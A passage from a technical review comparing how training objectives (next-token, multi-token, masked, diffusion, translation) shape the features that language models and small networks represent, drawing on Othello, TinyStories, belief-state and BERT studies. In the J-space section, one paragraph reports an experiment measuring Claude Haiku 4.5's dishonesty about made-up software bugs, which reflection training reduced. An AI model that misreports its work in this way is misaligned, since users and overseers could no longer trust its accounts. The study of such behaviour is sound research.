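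Usefulness can be defined precisely in this game. Rofin and colleagues counted an occupied square as useful if changing the disc's owner would change the set of legal moves, and useless otherwise. They trained a six-layer network on 5.12 million random games. Probes recovered useful squares better than useless ones at every layer, and the gap grew with depth.

To find out where each feature came from, they measured how far the direction w found by a probe was from its final state:

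R = ½ (w · h_now − w · h_final)²

A gradient component has positive *influence* if following it reduces R. They added up this influence over all of training. The calculation requires the final network, which doesn't exist until training ends, so they trained twice with the same starting weights and data order, and measured influence during the second run. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for the totals.

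| Component | Squares that affect the legal moves | Squares that do not |
|---|---|---|
| Direct learning | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-caching | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Circuit sharing | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| All three together | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

For squares that don't affect the legal moves, direct influence is indistinguishable from zero, while pre-caching and circuit sharing both make positive contributions. The network therefore learns these squares, but less well than the rest. This fits both the original finding that the network represents the board and later reports that this representation is fragile. Circuit sharing seems to contribute more than pre-caching. A square that is irrelevant now is often relevant at another point in the game, and the same weights track it throughout.

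These intervals come from one training run and 16 central squares at every fourth move. They don't show how much the balance would vary if someone retrained the network from different starting weights.

### Grammar in children's stories

The same method gives different results for grammar. Rofin and colleagues trained four-layer models on 64-token excerpts from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4. They probed for the ten most common parts of speech, the ten most common grammatical relations, and each token's position in the original story.

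Myopic models ended with a loss of 3.29, compared with 2.53 for ordinary models. These losses correspond to perplexities of about 27 and 13, so pre-caching matters a great deal for predicting even simple stories. But grammar probes did about equally well on both kinds of model, and direct influence on the grammatical features was far larger than pre-caching influence.

Grammar is therefore a poor example of a feature that the next word doesn't need. Knowing that the current word is an adjective narrows down what can follow, so next-token prediction rewards that knowledge directly. The experiment doesn't show whether agreement between distant words, for example, depends on pre-caching. The exception was the story-position feature, to which pre-caching began to contribute partway through training. The model can't work out this position by counting tokens, because each excerpt starts at a random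 point in its story.

### Estimating the routes in a larger model

Large models are too expensive to retrain for this kind of accounting. For Gemma 2 2B, Rofin and colleagues instead removed one feature at a time from the finished model and measured how much the model's predictions changed. If dₖ is the change in the predicted probabilities for token k (measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence), and the intervention is at position i, the ratio is

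Q = Σ dₖ / dᵢ₊₁, over k > i + 1

Features with a high Q mostly affect later tokens, while those with a low Q mostly affect the next one. The features came from a *sparse autoencoder*, a separate network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Removing the features with little effect on any token left 14,565.

Features related to code, mathematics or text structure were more common at both extremes of Q. The standard deviation of Q on a logarithmic scale was 1.63 for these features and 1.23 for the others. Strengthening high-Q features during generation also made the model produce more code and punctuation. Rofin and colleagues suggest that formal material calls for pre-caching because a model has to keep track of nested structure as it reads. That doesn't explain why such features are also common at the low end.

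Q is much weaker evidence about training than the Othello figures. It approximates the ratio of pre-caching to direct influence only for weights close to the final model's, and the derivation assumes that the final model fits the data perfectly. A feature could have developed because it helped with later tokens, then ended up mainly helping to predict the next one. The test passages also included only ten tokens after each intervention, so Q misses longer-range effects.

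Rofin and colleagues also trained linear maps on Gemma's activations to predict tokens up to five places beyond the next one. High-Q features contributed less to these maps than low-Q features, although they should have contributed most if pre-caching made such predictions possible. This supports what Wu and colleagues call the *breadcrumbs* hypothesis, that features which help with the next token often happen to help with later ones. An activation can therefore contain information about later words even if training never rewarded it for doing so.

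### Histories that differ only later

Sometimes theory can say exactly which distinctions a predictor will need later. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained transformers on sequences from hidden Markov models, which move at random between hidden states and emit a token at each step. An ideal observer of such a sequence keeps a *belief state*, a probability for each hidden state given the tokens so far. If η is the belief state, written as a row of probabilities, then after a token x it becomes

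η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾1)

where entry (i, j) of T⁽ˣ⁾ is the probability that the process, from state i, emits x and moves to state j, and 1 is a column of ones.

One example is a sequence that repeats a 0, a 1 and a random bit. Suppose an observer starts at an unknown point in the cycle. If they see "01", the random bit must come next. If they see "10", the next token is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. In both cases the next token is 0 with probability one half, so a model that only has to predict that token can treat the two histories alike. But if that token turns out to be 0, the one after it must be 0 in the first case ("010") and 1 in the second ("100"). A model that has merged the two histories will guess it wrongly half the time.

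This argument is conclusive for recurrent networks, which pass a single state from one token to the next. Shai and colleagues cite a theorem by Shalizi and Crutchfield (2001) which implies that such a network can't predict each next token optimally unless its state keeps everything relevant to the whole future. A transformer isn't limited in this way, because it can look back at earlier tokens. Shai and colleagues therefore only hypothesise that, in transformers, belief states must be present somewhere across the layers at each position.

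They tested it first on Mess3, a process with three hidden states whose belief states form a fractal pattern inside a triangle. A linear regression from the 64-dimensional vectors in the final layer recovered the fractal. The fit held up when they fitted the regression on only 20% of the inputs and tested it on the rest, and it collapsed when they shuffled which belief state went with which input. The fit also improved gradually during training as the loss fell.

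The second process, RRXOR, is a better test of features that the next token doesn't need, because many of its 36 belief states give the same probabilities for the next token. It emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. The regression failed on each layer alone, including the final one, but succeeded when it used all the layers together. Distances between the belief states recovered from the network matched the true distances closely (R² = 0.95) and matched differences in next-token probabilities much less well (R² = 0.31).

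The regression finds the directions that best fit the belief states, so these figures show that the distinctions are decodable, but not that they are salient. The loss doesn't require a linear representation, so something about training favours the linear solution. Shai and colleagues mention a transformer whose weights Rick Goldstein set by hand, which solves RRXOR perfectly without representing the belief states linearly.

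The missing geometry in RRXOR's final layer fits the Othello result. Distinctions that don't affect the next token don't change the output once they reach the last layer, so the network can drop them before then. Middle layers are a better place to look for them, and Shai and colleagues cite earlier work in which information about distant tokens peaked in those layers.

It is uncertain whether this carries over to real text. The experiments used at most five hidden states and three tokens. A full set of belief states for English would need far more dimensions than any model has, so a language model would have to compress them. The theory doesn't yet predict what the model would keep.

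### Rewarding later words directly

An obvious remedy is to change the objective so that it scores later words as well. *Multi-token prediction* asks the model at each position for the next H tokens instead of one:

−Σₜ Σₕ log p(xₜ₊ₕ given x₁ … xₜ), for h from 1 to H

In the repeating example, even H = 2 is enough to separate the two histories. After "01" the token after next is certain to be 0, while after "10" it is 0 only a quarter of the time. A model that gives both histories the same final vector therefore has a higher loss on that token. Multi-token prediction directly rewards keeping the histories distinct, whereas next-token prediction does so only through pre-caching or circuit sharing.

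However, a multi-token loss directly rewards predicting only the next H tokens. *The Belief State Transformer* (2024) proves that, for both next-token and multi-token prediction, there are sequences and models for which the vector entering the output stage is not a belief state. For example, suppose a text starts with a random bit, continues with H coin flips and ends by repeating the first bit. At the first position, the next H tokens are all coin flips, so keeping the bit in the final vector does not reduce the multi-token loss at that position.

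The paper's own architecture closes this gap by giving the model two inputs, the beginning of a text and a later part of it. The model has to predict the token after the beginning and the token just before the later part. The later part can start at any distance, so the vector for the beginning has to work with every possible continuation. The paper proves that an ideal version of this model learns belief states.

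*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) takes another approach and trains the network to predict its own next hidden vector. It defines a belief state without mentioning hidden states at all. A summary b of the text so far is a belief state if, for every (bounded) quantity f that depends on the future,

E[f(future) given b] = E[f(future) given the whole text so far]

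Predicting the next vector pushes a model towards vectors that summarise what is needed to predict the rest of the text. If each vector is enough to predict the next token and, once that token is known, the next vector, then it is also enough to predict the token after that, and so on to the end of the text.

These arguments concern what an ideal model must contain or what some model could leave out, not which features will account for most of the variance in a trained model. Shai and colleagues expect perfect multi-token predictors to have the same belief states as perfect next-token predictors, but spread differently across the layers. They trained models only on next-token prediction, so they didn't test this. RRXOR would be a good test, since a network trained to predict several tokens ahead should keep more of the belief-state geometry in its final layer. The breadcrumbs result suggests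 the difference would be smaller in language models, where features for the next word already carry some information about later ones.

### Words that a model could say

In July 2026 a group at Anthropic described a set of features in its Claude models that usually have little to do with the next word. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for directions that make a model more likely to say a particular word at some point, now or later. For each layer ℓ they computed

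J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_ℓ(t), over all t′ ≥ t

which is the average effect that a small change at position t has on the final layer at that position and every later one. They averaged over a thousand passages of text. Multiplying J by the model's output matrix gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary.

Only about 25 of these directions are strongly active at once. Gurnee and colleagues call the set of vectors that such small combinations can form the *J-space*, and found that it accounts for at most 10% of the variance in Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations. It affects some tasks much more than that share suggests. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has an active "spider" direction in its middle layers, though the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped "spider" for "ant", the answer changed from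 8 to 6. Such swaps produced the intended answer in 70% of 50 similar questions.

They also compared the J-space with the rest of the activations. For each unspoken concept, they found a direction by averaging activations over prompts that implied it, then split that direction into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part held 10–15% of the direction's variance. Swapping it changed the answer in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the remainder. When they stopped the remainder from altering the concept's J-space coordinates in later layers, swapping the remainder changed the answer in 6% of trials. In this report's terms, these features are used but not salient.

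Models mostly do not need these features to predict ordinary text. Researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space while the model worked on a Spanish passage. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Removing the ten most active J-space directions at each position also changed most next-word predictions only slightly, while the strongest version of this intervention reduced accuracy on two-step questions to near zero.

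Gurnee and colleagues found the J-space in a base model as well, before any of the further training that turns it into an assistant. They conclude that next-token prediction alone is enough to produce it, which is reasonable if "alone" means "without later training". But the base model and the assistant began with the same next-token training, so comparing them doesn't show whether the J-space comes from word prediction, the text or the architecture. The method also defines the directions by their effect on output words, so it is bound to find directions that correspond to words. This definition doesn't guarantee the intervention results, but they too come only from models that predict words. Gurnee and colleagues say they don't know when in pretraining the structure appears.

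One experiment comes closer to testing the objective. Researchers took unfinished task transcripts, added a question asking Claude Haiku 4.5 to reflect on its conduct, and trained the model to answer based on ethical principles. The loss covered only the reflection. In later tests that did not ask for reflection, the model's score for dishonesty about made-up software bugs fell from 0.25 to 0.07, and directions for words such as "ethical" and "honestly" became more active as it read the prompt. Removing the ethics-related directions raised the trained model's score to 0.22 but did not change the original model's score.

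The loss wasn't computed on the transcript, so direct learning can't explain the new features there. They must have come from pre-caching or circuit sharing. The experiment therefore shows, in a large production model, that computing the loss on some words can change the representations of others. But the reflections were also new training text, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the objective from that of the data.

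Gurnee and colleagues offer two explanations for why these features line up with words. A language model can act only by producing words, so a format close to its output may be convenient for intermediate results. Or the format may be convenient because the model's inputs are also words. Based on the first explanation, they predict that language models able to generate images could develop a visual component in the J-space. But such a model would normally be trained on images too, so finding that component would not show whether generating images or training on them had produced it.

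## Changing the objective while the text and the network stay the same

Several language studies have come close to changing only the objective, but they mostly measure either decodability or how well a model performs after further training on a task. These measures limit what we can learn from the studies about salience. They also help explain why two of the studies, from 2018 and 2022, seem to contradict each other.

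### Four objectives and an untrained network

Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, trained LSTMs, the recurrent networks that were standard before transformers, on English news text. They compared four objectives:

- **Language modelling:** predict the next word.
- **Translation:** produce the German version of the sentence.
- **Skip-thought:** produce a neighbouring sentence.
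- **Autoencoding:** reproduce the sentence itself.

For the last three, Zhang and Bowman probed the network's encoder, which reads the English sentence in both directions. Reading in both directions would give a language model the word it has to predict, so they trained one language model forwards and another backwards, then joined their vectors. All the representations had 1,000 numbers per word.

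The harder of their two grammar probes predicted a word's *supertag*, one of 1,327 labels that record how the word combines with its neighbours. The supertag of a transitive verb, for example, shows that the verb needs a subject on its left and an object on its right. The table gives the probe's accuracy (%) on the best layer of each network, after the network was trained on 5 million sentences. Each column is for a probe trained on a different number of the labelled sentences.

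| Network | All labels | 10% of labels | 1% of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward and backward language models | 92.6 | 89.6 | 83.0 |
| Translation | 92.2 | 88.9 | 81.2 |
| Skip-thought | 88.6 | 83.7 | 75.1 |
| Forward language model only | 84.0 | 81.4 | 74.3 |
| Autoencoding | 83.7 | 77.9 | 68.7 |
| Untrained network | 85.4 | 77.0 | 62.0 |
| No network: each word's most frequent tag | 71.6 | 68.3 | 62.3 |

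When the probe was trained on all the labels, a network frozen at its random starting weights beat the autoencoder, but with 1% of the labels it did no better than a lookup table. A random network scrambles its input, but the vector for each word still contains traces of the words around it, and a probe with enough examples can memorise which tags go with which combinations of words. To check this explanation, Zhang and Bowman trained probes to identify a word a few positions away. The untrained networks beat all the trained ones, so training had made the exact neighbouring words harder to recover even though it made grammar easier to recover.

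Untrained networks can also show patterns across layers that look learned. In most of the trained networks, part of speech was easier to read from the first layer than from the second, but this was also true before any training.

The paper's title holds for the paired language models, though their lead over translation is small. They also needed less data, scoring 92.5% after training on 1 million sentences, slightly more than translation scored with 5 million. Zhang and Bowman suggest that this is partly because a language model has a loss at every word, and the probes also predict one label per word.

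The forward model alone, the closest of these networks to GPT, scored 8 points below translation. It had no access to the words to the right, which often determine the supertag. The untrained network processes the sentence in both directions, so its small lead over the forward model mostly shows the value of having the rest of the sentence, not that next-word training removes syntax.

The autoencoders' poor results are easier to attribute to the objective. Their perplexity was about 1, so they copied sentences almost perfectly, which requires no grammar. More text did not reliably help them, but Skip-thought rose from 84.4% with 1 million sentences to 90.3% with 63 million and was still improving, so its rank depends partly on the amount of data.

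### Labels that seem to have nothing to do with language

Alajrami and Aletras (2022), in *How does the pre-training objective affect what large language models learn*, expected a similar result from transformers and didn't get it. They trained versions of BERT, the model that popularised masked prediction, on 2.7 billion tokens of books and Wikipedia. They used five objectives:

- **Masked prediction:** choose 15% of the tokens, replace most of them with a mask, and predict the originals. (A tenth of the chosen tokens become random tokens instead, and another tenth stay as they are.)
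- **Manipulated-word detection:** replace 10% of the tokens with others from the same passage and another 10% with random ones from the vocabulary, then detect the replacements.
- **First character:** predict only the first character of a hidden token, from 29 classes.
- **ASCII sum:** add up the numeric codes of the characters in a hidden token, divide by five, and predict the remainder.
- **Random label:** assign each hidden token a random number from 0 to 4, and predict that number.

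Alajrami and Aletras call the first two objectives linguistically motivated. They expected the other three to teach a network less about language, because a person would struggle to see any connection between the input and the label.

They tested nine properties of sentences, training each probe on 100,000 examples. The table shows the 12-layer models' scores on three of these tests, their average across all nine, and their score on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, after fine-tuning (further training of the whole network). In the "replaced word" test, the probe predicts whether a noun or verb in the sentence has been swapped for another, so guessing would score 50%. The figures for the untrained network come from earlier work by Jawahar and colleagues.

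| Objective | Tense | Subject number | Replaced word | Average of nine probes | GLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked prediction | 88.5 | 87.4 | 61.7 | 76.4 | 79.8 |
| Manipulated-word detection | 87.8 | 88.7 | 59.6 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| First character | 86.0 | 88.9 | 56.5 | 76.4 | 76.7 |
| ASCII sum | 88.7 | 89.1 | 54.0 | 76.1 | 75.2 |
| Random label | 72.1 | 74.3 | 50.4 | 67.3 | 56.4 |
| Untrained | 63.8 | 67.4 | 50.6 | 58.2 | – |

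Excluding the model trained on random labels, the averages differ by only two points. On one syntactic test, identifying the main constituents of a sentence, the ASCII model scored 81.4% and the masked-prediction model 76.9%. (The paper's discussion reports 83.6% for masked prediction, but its results table lists that score under manipulated-word detection.) Alajrami and Aletras suggest that the data and model size may matter more than the objective.

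### Why the two studies seem to disagree

The ASCII and first-character objectives are closer to word prediction than they look. Both labels are computed from the hidden word, so an ideal model has to work out which words could fill the gap and then add up their probabilities:

p(label k given context) = Σ p(w given context), over all words w with label k

In the four-word vocabulary from the earlier example, the ASCII remainders are 4 for "dog", 2 for "cat", 1 for "rose" and 3 for "tulip". No two words share a remainder, so predicting the remainder is the same task as predicting the word. The same is true of predicting the first character, which is also different for each word. Both objectives would therefore produce the same table of words and contexts as ordinary word prediction, and hence the same animal and plant directions. Predicting the word's length would not, because "dog" and "cat"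 have the same length and would be merged.

In a real vocabulary, thousands of words share each remainder, so a remainder carries much less information than the word itself. It carries at most 2.3 bits, compared with at most 4.9 for a first character and up to 14.9 for a word from a vocabulary of 30,000. But remainders are almost unrelated to meaning, so they seldom group a whole category of words under one label, as a more meaningful label might. Two contexts that are usually followed by different words will therefore usually be followed by different mixtures of remainders.

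Both objectives remove some distinctions between words. "Dog" and "dogs" share a first character, and they also have the same remainder because the code for "s" is 115, a multiple of five. If both words are single tokens, neither objective rewards a model for guessing whether the hidden noun is singular or plural. Yet both models did slightly better on subject number than the model trained with masked prediction. A likely reason is that both objectives still reward using a visible noun's number to predict a hidden verb, since "is" and "are" have different remainders and different first characters. The noun is also visible in the test sentences, which makes its number easier for the probe to detect.

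The replaced-word test comes closer to measuring whether a model's representations encode which particular words belong in a context. Scores on this test do differ by objective, and the ranking from highest to lowest is the same at all three model sizes: masked prediction, manipulated-word detection, first character, ASCII sum, random label. Among the objectives that hide a token, the score falls as the label carries less information about that token. The average over nine probes hides this pattern. It also hides an advantage for manipulated-word detection on a task close to its own training objective, detecting when two adjacent words had been swapped, where it scored 91.3%, 5 points above masked prediction.

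The results for random labels are more puzzling, because nothing in the text can predict the labels. The 12-layer model trained on them clearly fell behind, but the four-layer one averaged 71.9% on the probes, compared with 73.3% for masked prediction. It is unclear how much of that 71.9% needs no training, because the only untrained scores are for the 12-layer network. The drop at 12 layers may also not be entirely due to the labels, because the random-label model trained at a twentieth of the learning rate used for masked prediction, while the four-layer models shared a learning rate.

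The probes could also have narrowed the gaps. In Zhang and Bowman's results, the paired language models' lead over the autoencoder grew from 8.9 points to 14.3 when the probe was trained on 1% of the labels instead of all of them. Alajrami and Aletras used a large training set and a nonlinear probe, both of which tend to favour representations in which a feature is present but hard to extract. The probes can't account for all of the trained networks' performance, since the untrained 12-layer network scored far below them.

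The main scores also come from whichever layer did best for each model. For sentence length, the best layers all scored between 93% and 96%. In the final layer, the model trained with masked prediction scored only 73.9%, while the one trained on random labels scored 93.6%. The objective therefore had little effect on how well sentence length could be read from the best layer, but a large effect on how easily it could be read from the final one.

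Even if probe scores were identical, features could still differ in salience. If an objective has only five labels, the centred table of labels and contexts has at most four non-zero singular values. By the earlier argument about the last layer, the loss would then directly reward at most four directions at the hidden positions, whereas a loss for predicting whole words could reward thousands.

Alajrami and Aletras's probes were also poorly suited to detecting such a difference. They read the vector at a special marker that opens every input, where the objectives that hide tokens apply no loss. Those objectives can shape that vector only indirectly, through the pre-caching and circuit sharing that Rofin and colleagues describe.

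The two studies therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Zhang and Bowman included an objective that a network can satisfy by copying, and networks trained on it learned little syntax. Alajrami and Aletras mostly compared objectives that require a model to work out which words fit a context, and models trained on those learned similar amounts.

### Translation against language modelling, in six languages

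In *A Comparison of Language Modeling and Translation as Multilingual Pretraining Objectives*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2024) studied translation again, using transformers. Their text came from United Nations documents and film subtitles in Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish. They used every document once as continuous text and once as part of a translated pair. All the models had 12 layers and vectors of 512 numbers.

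Two of the models were encoder–decoders, which have one stack of layers that processes the input and another that generates the output. One was trained to translate and the other to restore corrupted text. The translation model was more accurate in every language on sentiment, named entities, parts of speech and inference between sentences. On English parts of speech, a probe scored 92.2% on the translation model and 78.9% on the restoration model. After fine-tuning, the scores were 96.0% and 92.4%.

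This is compatible with Zhang and Bowman's results, even though they ranked language modelling above translation. Restoring a corrupted sentence is closer to autoencoding than to next-word prediction, because much of the output copies the input, and translation beat autoencoding in their study too.

The other three models had a single stack. One predicted the next token, one predicted masked tokens, and one generated a sentence followed by its translation, again one token at a time. Their ranking depended on whether they were probed or fine-tuned. Probes for English parts of speech scored 69.1% on the next-token model, 63.0% on the translation model and 37.9% on the masked model. But after fine-tuning, the masked model came first in every language. In Spanish, it scored 44.3% with a probe and 94.5% after fine-tuning, while the fine-tuned next-token model scored 90.5%.

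Fine-tuning may have uncovered information that the probe couldn't read, or the masked model may have learned the tags quickly from the new examples. The two scores aren't enough to distinguish these explanations. Li and colleagues also probed only the last layer of these models, where Alajrami and Aletras's masked model had lost information about sentence length. Probing a middle layer might have given a different ranking.

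Li and colleagues conclude that the best objective depends on the architecture, but they call the evidence tentative because they pretrained each model only once. They repeated the probing and fine-tuning with five random seeds, but that doesn't show how much the results would vary between pretraining runs.

### Next-token against masked prediction at a larger scale

Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2025), in *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?*, worked at a much larger scale, training 38 models with between 210 million and 1 billion parameters, most of them on up to 100 billion tokens of educational web text. They gave every model the same samples in the same order, then fine-tuned the models on 12 datasets. The table gives average scores for the 610-million-parameter models, with 40% of tokens masked during masked prediction. The last column is for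 a model that spent the first quarter of its training on next-token prediction.

| Task | Next-token only | Masked only | Next-token, then masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classification | 83.6 | 87.0 | 87.9 |
| Named entities | 92.7 | 92.2 | 93.1 |
| Question answering | 42.1 | 62.8 | 67.8 |
| Document retrieval | 76.2 | 79.6 | 79.9 |

Masked prediction did better than next-token prediction on everything except named entities. Among the question-answering datasets, the gap was largest on ReCoRD, where a model has to choose which entity from a passage fills a blank. The masked model scored 39.9 and the next-token model 0.4.

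It is hard to say how much of this is due to the prediction target, because the attention mask differed too. The next-token models were trained with a causal mask and had to learn to use later words during fine-tuning, while the masked models had used context on both sides from the start. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues attribute the question-answering gap to the lack of two-sided attention in training. Training a masked-prediction model with a causal mask would help separate the two causes.

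The share of tokens masked is also part of the objective, and no single share was best. More masking tended to help larger models and document retrieval. But some of the variation looks like chance. At 1 billion parameters, the question-answering score was 68.4 with 20% masking, 62.0 with 30% and 70.3 with 40%. The paper's error bars cover repeated fine-tuning but not differences between pretraining runs, which could account for part of a gap of a few points between two objectives.

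A better-replicated example comes from speech research. *The Learning Objective Governs Perceptual Narrowing* (2026) trained the same speech encoder with ten seeds per objective, and performance on Mandarin rose under masked prediction and fell under reconstruction every time. But the loss does not explain every difference between speech models. *Iterative refinement, not training objective, makes HuBERT behave differently from wav2vec 2.0* (2025) swapped one model's loss for the other's and attributes the difference in behaviour to repeated refinement of the training targets, although those targets are also part of what a model must predict.

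*Seq vs Seq* trained paired models on up to 2 trillion tokens and found the same division of strengths in text. Its masked model with 150 million parameters scored 89.2% on MNLI, which tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, while a next-token model with 400 million parameters scored 88.2%. Next-token models did better overall at tasks that involve generating text.

The researchers also compared the outputs of models in the same suite by testing which pronouns they predicted in sentences about occupations. Half the sentences called for a stereotypically male pronoun and half for a female one. Masked models predicted gender-neutral pronouns more often, while both types leaned towards male ones. The training text was the same, so the objective and attention mask are the obvious causes. However, the test differed slightly between the two types, because masked models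 filled a blank whereas next-token models assigned a probability to each complete sentence.

### Next-token training followed by masked training

Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues often got the best results by using both objectives in turn. Training on next-token prediction for about the first quarter and masked prediction for the rest gave better results than masked prediction alone on classification, named entity recognition and question answering. This held at all three training lengths they tried, although runs of different lengths shared some early checkpoints.

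They also took two finished models, one trained by each method, and trained both for another 22,000 steps of masked prediction, about half the length of their original training. The model that had started with next-token prediction overtook the other on classification, 88.4 to 87.5, and was slightly ahead on named entities and retrieval. On question answering, it had started more than 20 points behind and finished one point behind.

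Next-token prediction may help early on because it scores a guess at every token, while masked prediction in these experiments scored only 40% of them. After 2,000 steps, the next-token model led by 73.6 to 68.2 on classification and by 47.8 to 30.6 on retrieval. The masked model needed 5,000 steps to be scored on as many tokens. It then reached 72.5 on classification, close to the next-token model's score at 2,000 steps, and 54.5 on retrieval, which was higher. The early lead may therefore be due more to the number of scored guesses than to how much the model learns from each one. The comparison isn't exact, because the masked model had read two and a half times as much text by then.

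*Seq vs Seq* reached a different conclusion about switching. Finished next-token models given 50 billion tokens of masked training still didn't catch up with models trained only by masked prediction. At 400 million parameters, the converted model scored 41.4 on retrieval, while the model trained only by masked prediction scored 42.2. The conversion barely helped on MNLI. Masked models switched to next-token training also fell short, by more than 6 points on generative tasks at 1 billion parameters.

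*Seq vs Seq* attributes the disagreement to scale. It argues that next-token prediction benefits from scoring every token when there are only 100 billion tokens to train on, but that this advantage fades when text is plentiful. The early checkpoints above fit that explanation. But the two studies also trained for very different lengths of time after switching objectives. In *Seq vs Seq*, the extra training used 50 billion tokens, about 2.5% of the original 2 trillion, whereas Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues' extra masked training came to about 52% of the original run. The converted models in *Seq vs Seq* may have needed longer. No experiment has varied the scale and the length of the switch separately, so both explanations remain possible.

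### Comparing similarities instead of accuracy

None of these text comparisons measured salience. Measuring it would be fairly easy, because the models from Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues and from *Seq vs Seq* are public. Someone could regress the representations on features such as tense, topic or month, as Lampinen and colleagues did for small networks, and compare the variance explained under each objective.

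The closest existing result comes from a study of how adults learn languages. In *Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small two-layer transformers on Brocanto2, an artificial language with a limited vocabulary and grammar. One model learned to predict the next token, another learned to judge whether sentences were grammatical, and a third learned both. The first model produced grammatical sentences 91% of the time, and the second judged every test sentence correctly.

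For each layer of each model, the researchers tabulated how much the representations of the language materials differed from one another, then correlated the tables from different models. This measures representational similarity, so it comes closer to measuring salience than a probe does. The correlation between the next-token model and the grammaticality model was only 0.08 in both hidden layers. The model trained on both tasks correlated more strongly with the grammaticality model (0.36 and 0.54 in the two layers) than with the next-token model (0.30 and 0.27).

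These figures suggest that two objectives can lead models to arrange the same small language in almost unrelated ways. A correlation between two tables doesn't show which features became more or less salient, however. Yang and colleagues also point out that the training inputs and labels differed along with the objectives. And we would need to know how closely two next-token models agree when they differ only in their starting weights before attributing a correlation of 0.08 to the objective.

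## Denoising whole sequences, and changing the objective partway through training

The masked-prediction models in the comparisons above were trained with a fixed share of the words hidden, and such models are poorly suited to generating text. Masked diffusion models are trained with varying shares hidden, up to all of the words, and the largest ones generate text well enough to compete with next-token models. Researchers can therefore compare masked diffusion and next-token models of similar size and ability. Some diffusion models were first trained on next-token prediction, so researchers can also use them to test how much of the first objective's effect remains after training on a second.

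### The contexts that each objective scores

Masked diffusion picks a random fraction of the words to mask in each text and divides the loss by that fraction. With this weighting, when the model predicts a given word, the number of other words visible is equally likely to be anything from none to all of them. For any given number, every set of visible words is also equally likely.

In "The fair opens in April and closes in May", next-token prediction scores the guess at "April" in one context, the four words before it. Masked diffusion scores it in 256 contexts, one for each subset of the other eight words. The 70 contexts with exactly four visible words share one ninth of the weight equally, so the one that next-token prediction uses gets 1/630. For a whole text, the masked diffusion loss equals the next-word loss averaged over every possible order of revealing the words. These nine words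 have 362,880 such orders, including left to right.

At a hidden position, the gradient for the last layer's vector has the same form as in next-token prediction, but the contexts differ, and so does the table of words and contexts. Different months fit the gap in "The fair opens in ___ and closes in May" and "The fair opens in ___ and closes in October". Masked diffusion trains a model to distinguish the two at the gap, while in next-token prediction the context for both is just "The fair opens in".

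The gradient also reaches different vectors. In a next-token model, the vector at "April" has to record that word and predict "and". A diffusion model like LLaDA (the eight-billion-parameter model from Nie and colleagues) has a loss only at hidden positions, so the last-layer vector at a visible word gets no gradient. In lower layers, the vectors at visible words get gradient through attention from the hidden positions, much as in pre-caching, except that the hidden words can be on either side.

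A diffusion model's features also depend on how much of the text is hidden. *Rate-Resolved Text Evaluation with Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) includes a small check on LLaDA with 10%, 50% and 90% of the tokens masked. A linear probe identified the lexical class of a hidden token much better at low masking than at high masking, as expected with more context visible. Because features depend on the masking level, *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) trains sparse autoencoders for diffusion models on activations from the whole range of levels. A claim that a feature is salient in such a model has to specify the masking level as well as the texts.

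### An early plateau in LLaDA

*A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs* (Goel, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2026) compared three models with seven or eight billion parameters. LLaDA was trained by masked diffusion from the start, Qwen2.5 by next-token prediction, and Dream-7B by masked diffusion starting from Qwen2.5's weights. The researchers measured the cosine similarity between each token's vectors in consecutive layers, which is 1 if a layer leaves the vector's direction unchanged.

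In LLaDA, the similarity stayed above 0.95 for roughly the first 13 of its 32 layers and then fell, with the lowest values near the end. Qwen2.5 and Dream had no such plateau, and lower-similarity layers appeared as early as layers 2 to 6. Goel and colleagues also compared neighbouring tokens within a layer. LLaDA's vectors changed little from one token to the next in the first half of the network, whereas the vectors in Qwen2.5 and Dream changed substantially at every depth. They call the pattern in Qwen2.5 and Dream recency bias, because the latest token dominates the vector.

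If a layer barely turns the vectors, a model might work without it. Goel and colleagues tested this by skipping the layers with the highest similarity, never two in a row, and passing each vector straight to the next layer. The table gives the percentage of its original score that each model kept. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems, and the averages cover two mathematics and two coding tests.

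| Model | GSM8K, 4 skipped | GSM8K, 6 skipped | Average, 2 skipped | Average, 4 skipped | Average, 6 skipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B-Instruct | 94 | 94 | 102 | 93 | 92 |
| Dream-7B-Base | 68 | 22 | 78 | 65 | 17 |
| Dream-7B-Instruct | 18 | 4 | 85 | 29 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 42 | 6 | 85 | 43 | 5 |

With a quarter of its layers skipped, LLaDA kept between 60% and 94% of its score on each test, while Qwen2.5 kept 37–47% with only a seventh skipped. Qwen2.5's smaller total of 28 layers, which makes each skipped layer a larger share of the network, therefore can't explain the gap. However, LLaDA's early layers are not redundant as a group. When the researchers allowed consecutive layers among the eight they skipped, LLaDA kept only 40% of its GSM8K score, down from 94%.

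### How much of the plateau comes from the objective

Goel and colleagues conclude that diffusion objectives, rather than architecture alone, produce this redundancy. They studied only one diffusion model trained from scratch, because they knew of no other of comparable size. LLaDA and Qwen2.5 also differ in their training text, training recipe, number of layers and attention pattern, and any of these could affect how redundant the early layers are.

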